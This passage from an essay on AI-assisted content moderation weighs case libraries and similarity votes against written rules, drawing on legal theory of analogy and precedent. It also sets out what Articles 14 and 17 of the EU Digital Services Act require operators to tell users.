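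An operator who adds a safe case close to an unsafe one is doing something similar. A case library is probably best at this gradual refinement, because reviewers can deal with exceptions as they arise. But a vote doesn't enforce Lamond's second condition. If the operator adds several safe chapters from crime novels close to one stored poisoning plan, the chapters could outvote the plan even when a user requests something almost identical to the plan. A check based on Horty's model of consistency could detect this if reviewers had recorded the relevant factors and their reasons.

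Schauer and Spellman take a middle position. They accept that every analogy depends on some principle, but cite psychological research indicating that people often move from one case to another without consciously applying it. Training determines what they notice. A specialist in negligence law, unlike most people, may immediately connect a defective car with a snail in an opaque bottle of ginger beer, because in both cases the buyer couldn't have discovered the defect.

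On this view, a general-purpose encoder is like an untrained reader, and an encoder trained on moderation decisions might make better comparisons. Schauer and Spellman also report that skill with analogies tends not to transfer between fields. Their finding concerns people, but it would be sensible to test an encoder separately on gambling, self-harm and each other policy area. An encoder also outputs only a number, so it can't try to state the principle as an expert can when asked.

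Priel objects to the claim that analogies don't constrain anyone. A method still limits a decision if it makes some outcomes seem more natural or excludes some possible rules, even if it doesn't determine one answer. This seems right, and it fits a system that shows a reviewer past cases as advice.

Sherwin (1999), in *A Defense of Analogical Reasoning in Law*, defends reasoning by analogy while doubting its logic. Sherwin argues that comparing cases gives judges a lot of information, draws on the work of many earlier judges, counteracts the temptation to dismiss past decisions and keeps the law from changing too fast. The first three benefits carry over well to moderation. The fourth is only partly a benefit for an operator, who may want verdicts to change the same day as the policy.

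### What a rule gives people in advance

A person looking for analogies can choose the past case that best helps with the present decision. In *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) Is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, Schauer (2008) argues that precedent is different because it binds decision-makers even when they disagree with it. Case law grounding uses precedents that bind in this way, although the decision-maker still chooses which cases apply. People can disagree about that choice, and a clear rule would remove much of the disagreement.

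A rule also lets people know what is allowed before they act. Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) use the example of speed limits in *Bending the Rules*. With a limit of 50 miles per hour, drivers know exactly what is forbidden, while a ban on unreasonable speed leaves much of the decision to the police and courts. The precise rule catches some safe drivers and lets others drive dangerously just below the limit, but drivers can plan ahead to comply with it.

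Keydar and colleagues studied Facebook's policy on hate speech, which became more rule-like over the years, at least until 2025. They argue that enforcement moved in the opposite direction as language models took over more of it, and that these models in effect apply "rules by the millions", which nobody can oversee in the usual way. A case library nearly fits this description too. Each of CaseLaw's 40,000 cases works like a tiny rule that gives one vote to a label when a post is similar enough to meet that case's threshold. An auditor can read these rules, but a user couldn't realistically work out from 40,000 of them what is allowed.

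Publishing the library would also expose other people's posts and help users evade the classifier. An operator could instead let users see how a draft would be classified before they post it. This would make decisions more predictable without a written rule, but evaders could use it too, and users whose drafts failed wouldn't learn what to change.

Written rules make decisions predictable only if moderators follow them. In the Reddit communities that Chen and Zhang studied, a user who relied on the published guidelines would often have been wrong about what the moderators would remove.

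### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, an operator may have to publish its rules. Two articles of the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, govern what companies must tell users about moderation, and neither exempts small companies.

Article 14 covers providers of intermediary services, which include internet access providers, web hosts, social networks and online marketplaces. Their terms must state any restrictions on what users may provide, in clear and unambiguous language. They must also describe the procedures and tools used for moderation, including automated decisions and human review. Providers must inform users of significant changes to the terms and apply the restrictions carefully, objectively and proportionately.

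Article 17 covers only hosting services, which store material at their users' request, as social networks do. When such a service removes or demotes a user's content, or suspends payments or an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the terms, it must give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons. There are exceptions, for example for deceptive commercial content in high volumes and for users whose contact details the service doesn't have. If the content broke the terms, the statement must include:

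- the kind of restriction and, where relevant, where it applies and how long it lasts
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- any use of automated means
- the term that the service relied on, with an explanation of why the content breaks it
- the ways in which the user can contest the decision.

Similar cases alone would not satisfy these requirements. Telling a user only that "your post resembles these three posts, which we removed" doesn't identify a term or explain how the post breaks it. A restriction that exists only in the labels of a private library would also fail Article 14. For example, if an operator banned betting tips just by relabelling cases, its terms would no longer describe what it forbids.

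Cases can still help explain a decision. A statement could cite the term that forbids betting tips, point to the sentence in which the user recommends a bet, and add a similar example that the service removed. It would be risky for an operator to keep the term very broad, such as a ban on "harmful content", and leave the details to the cases, because Article 17 requires reasons to be as precise and specific as is reasonably possible.

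A vote can also produce a verdict without a reason for it. Suppose the three cases nearest to a post are all unsafe, one because of gambling, one because of fraud and one because of spam. The vote is unanimous, but each case broke a different term of the policy, and the post may not break any of them. The operator could record which term each case broke and remove a post automatically only when most of the retrieved cases broke the same one. Otherwise a person should decide. If a language model chose a term afterwards, the explanation would look complete, but the stated reason would have played no part in the decision.

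Article 17 applies to material that users provide, so its effect on AI outputs depends on who publishes them. A social network that removes an AI-generated image posted by a user must give that user reasons. A chatbot company that withholds its own model's reply isn't removing anything the user provided, so the article doesn't seem to require it to give reasons.
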